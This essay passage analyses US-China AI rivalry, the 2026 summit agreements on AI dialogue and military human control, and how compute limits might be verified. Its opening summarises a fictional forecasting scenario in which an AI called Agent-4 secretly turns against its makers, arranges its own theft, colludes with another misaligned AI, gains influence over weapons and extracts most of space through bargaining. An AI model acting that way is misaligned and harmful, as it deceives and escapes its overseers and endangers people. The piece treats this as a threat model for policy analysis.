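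*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario published in January 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how rivalry between AI systems might end. At the start of 2027, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development, and a Chinese company is more than six months behind. One American AI, Agent-4, secretly turns against its makers and lets Chinese spies steal it. It then allies with the Chinese company's AI, which is also misaligned. To make sure that neither betrays the other, they form a new entity out of hundreds of thousands of copies of both.

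The US government shuts down Agent-4 in the United States and moves most of its maker's computing power to a competitor whose AI, Elara-3, is loyal to people. The merged company spends 20% of its computing power on keeping its AI aligned and under control. Meanwhile, Agent-4 spreads to other governments and gains influence over their weapons. After Iranian drones strike a data center in the United Arab Emirates, the three AIs negotiate. The two misaligned AIs leave Earth alone and get 75% of space between them, and people and Elara-3 get the other 25%.

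The misaligned AIs get 75% of space even though they had put their chance of taking over at only 10%. In Fearon's bargaining model, a side with a 10% chance of winning can get that share only if the war itself would harm its opponent by the equivalent of at least 65% of the prize. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts the split because it hates the death and destruction a war would bring, and avoids risk on behalf of the people it serves. This is another case of the extortion problem, because the deal avoids a ruinous war but people lose three quarters of space.

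A story can't show how likely any of this is, since its author chose the numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's members, finds the sequence "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out. He takes the scenario seriously partly because similar events happen often in the group's role-playing exercises.

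### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Actual negotiations have produced much less. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that after President Trump visited China in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI. The leaders met again in Washington in September. Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

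At the September summit, the U.S. and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) describes a White House fact sheet announcing both measures, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two points. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other.

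Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account of the meeting had one line on AI, which called for better communication and coordination, preventing security risks, and keeping AI "always under human control". Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The most specific commitment comes from a spoken statement by Bessent, who told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI and not to let AI act on its own in major military operations. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. In the same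 week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

None of these agreements limits what either country may build or spend, so they can't have reduced the security share directly. They could still prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in such talks even if it doesn't trust China or slow its own work.

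Both countries also seem to be taking the shared dangers more seriously, which is what makes restraint possible in the RAND model. Thorbecke reports that a Chinese policy framework released in September added loss of control to its list of risks. The Chinese company Tencent published independent tests of its latest model for extreme risks, and DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. These steps are voluntary, and a rival can't learn from them how fast a company is moving.

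### What a verifiable limit would need

A limit on AI has to apply to something inspectors can count. Large data centers are the obvious candidate, because they are hard to hide and use a lot of electricity. But the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips are being used for as well as count them, preferably without learning the owner's secrets.

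The AI Futures Project scenario shows what this might involve if the tools weren't ready. For the first few months, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can use them for training. Foreign inspectors work in the data centers that stay open, and intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total. Tamper-resistant devices then take over some of the checking. It takes nearly a year to manufacture enough new chips that can run only the AI that enforces the treaty.

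Shutting down 90% of computing power for three months would be expensive, but most of the expense would come once. The shutdown would remove about 22% of a year's supply of computing power. A race that diverted 5% every year would take as much in four and a half years. Permanent inspections would add to the cost of the treaty, and the scenario predicts economic disarray while the machines are off.

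How much hidden computing power a treaty can tolerate depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose a dangerous project would take one month on all the world's AI chips. On a hidden 5% of them, it would take about 20 months, which gives inspectors time to find it. If better methods cut the computation needed to a tenth, the same hidden chips could finish in two months. A limit that was safe when countries signed the treaty could therefore become too loose even if no one hid more chips.

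Inspectors would also have to be careful about what they reveal. Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need to see whether their rivals are keeping to the agreed pace, because they can't punish cheating they don't detect. In the Armstrong model, however, learning that a race is close makes both sides take more risks. Ideally, inspections would confirm that a rival is obeying the limit without showing how capable its AI is.

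A pledge to keep human approval in military AI systems would be even harder to verify than a limit on data centers. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a missile whether a person must approve its launch, and a software update could remove that step in minutes. Each side could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved what, but would have to let the other examine some of its most closely guarded systems. Human approval also slows decisions, so a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too.
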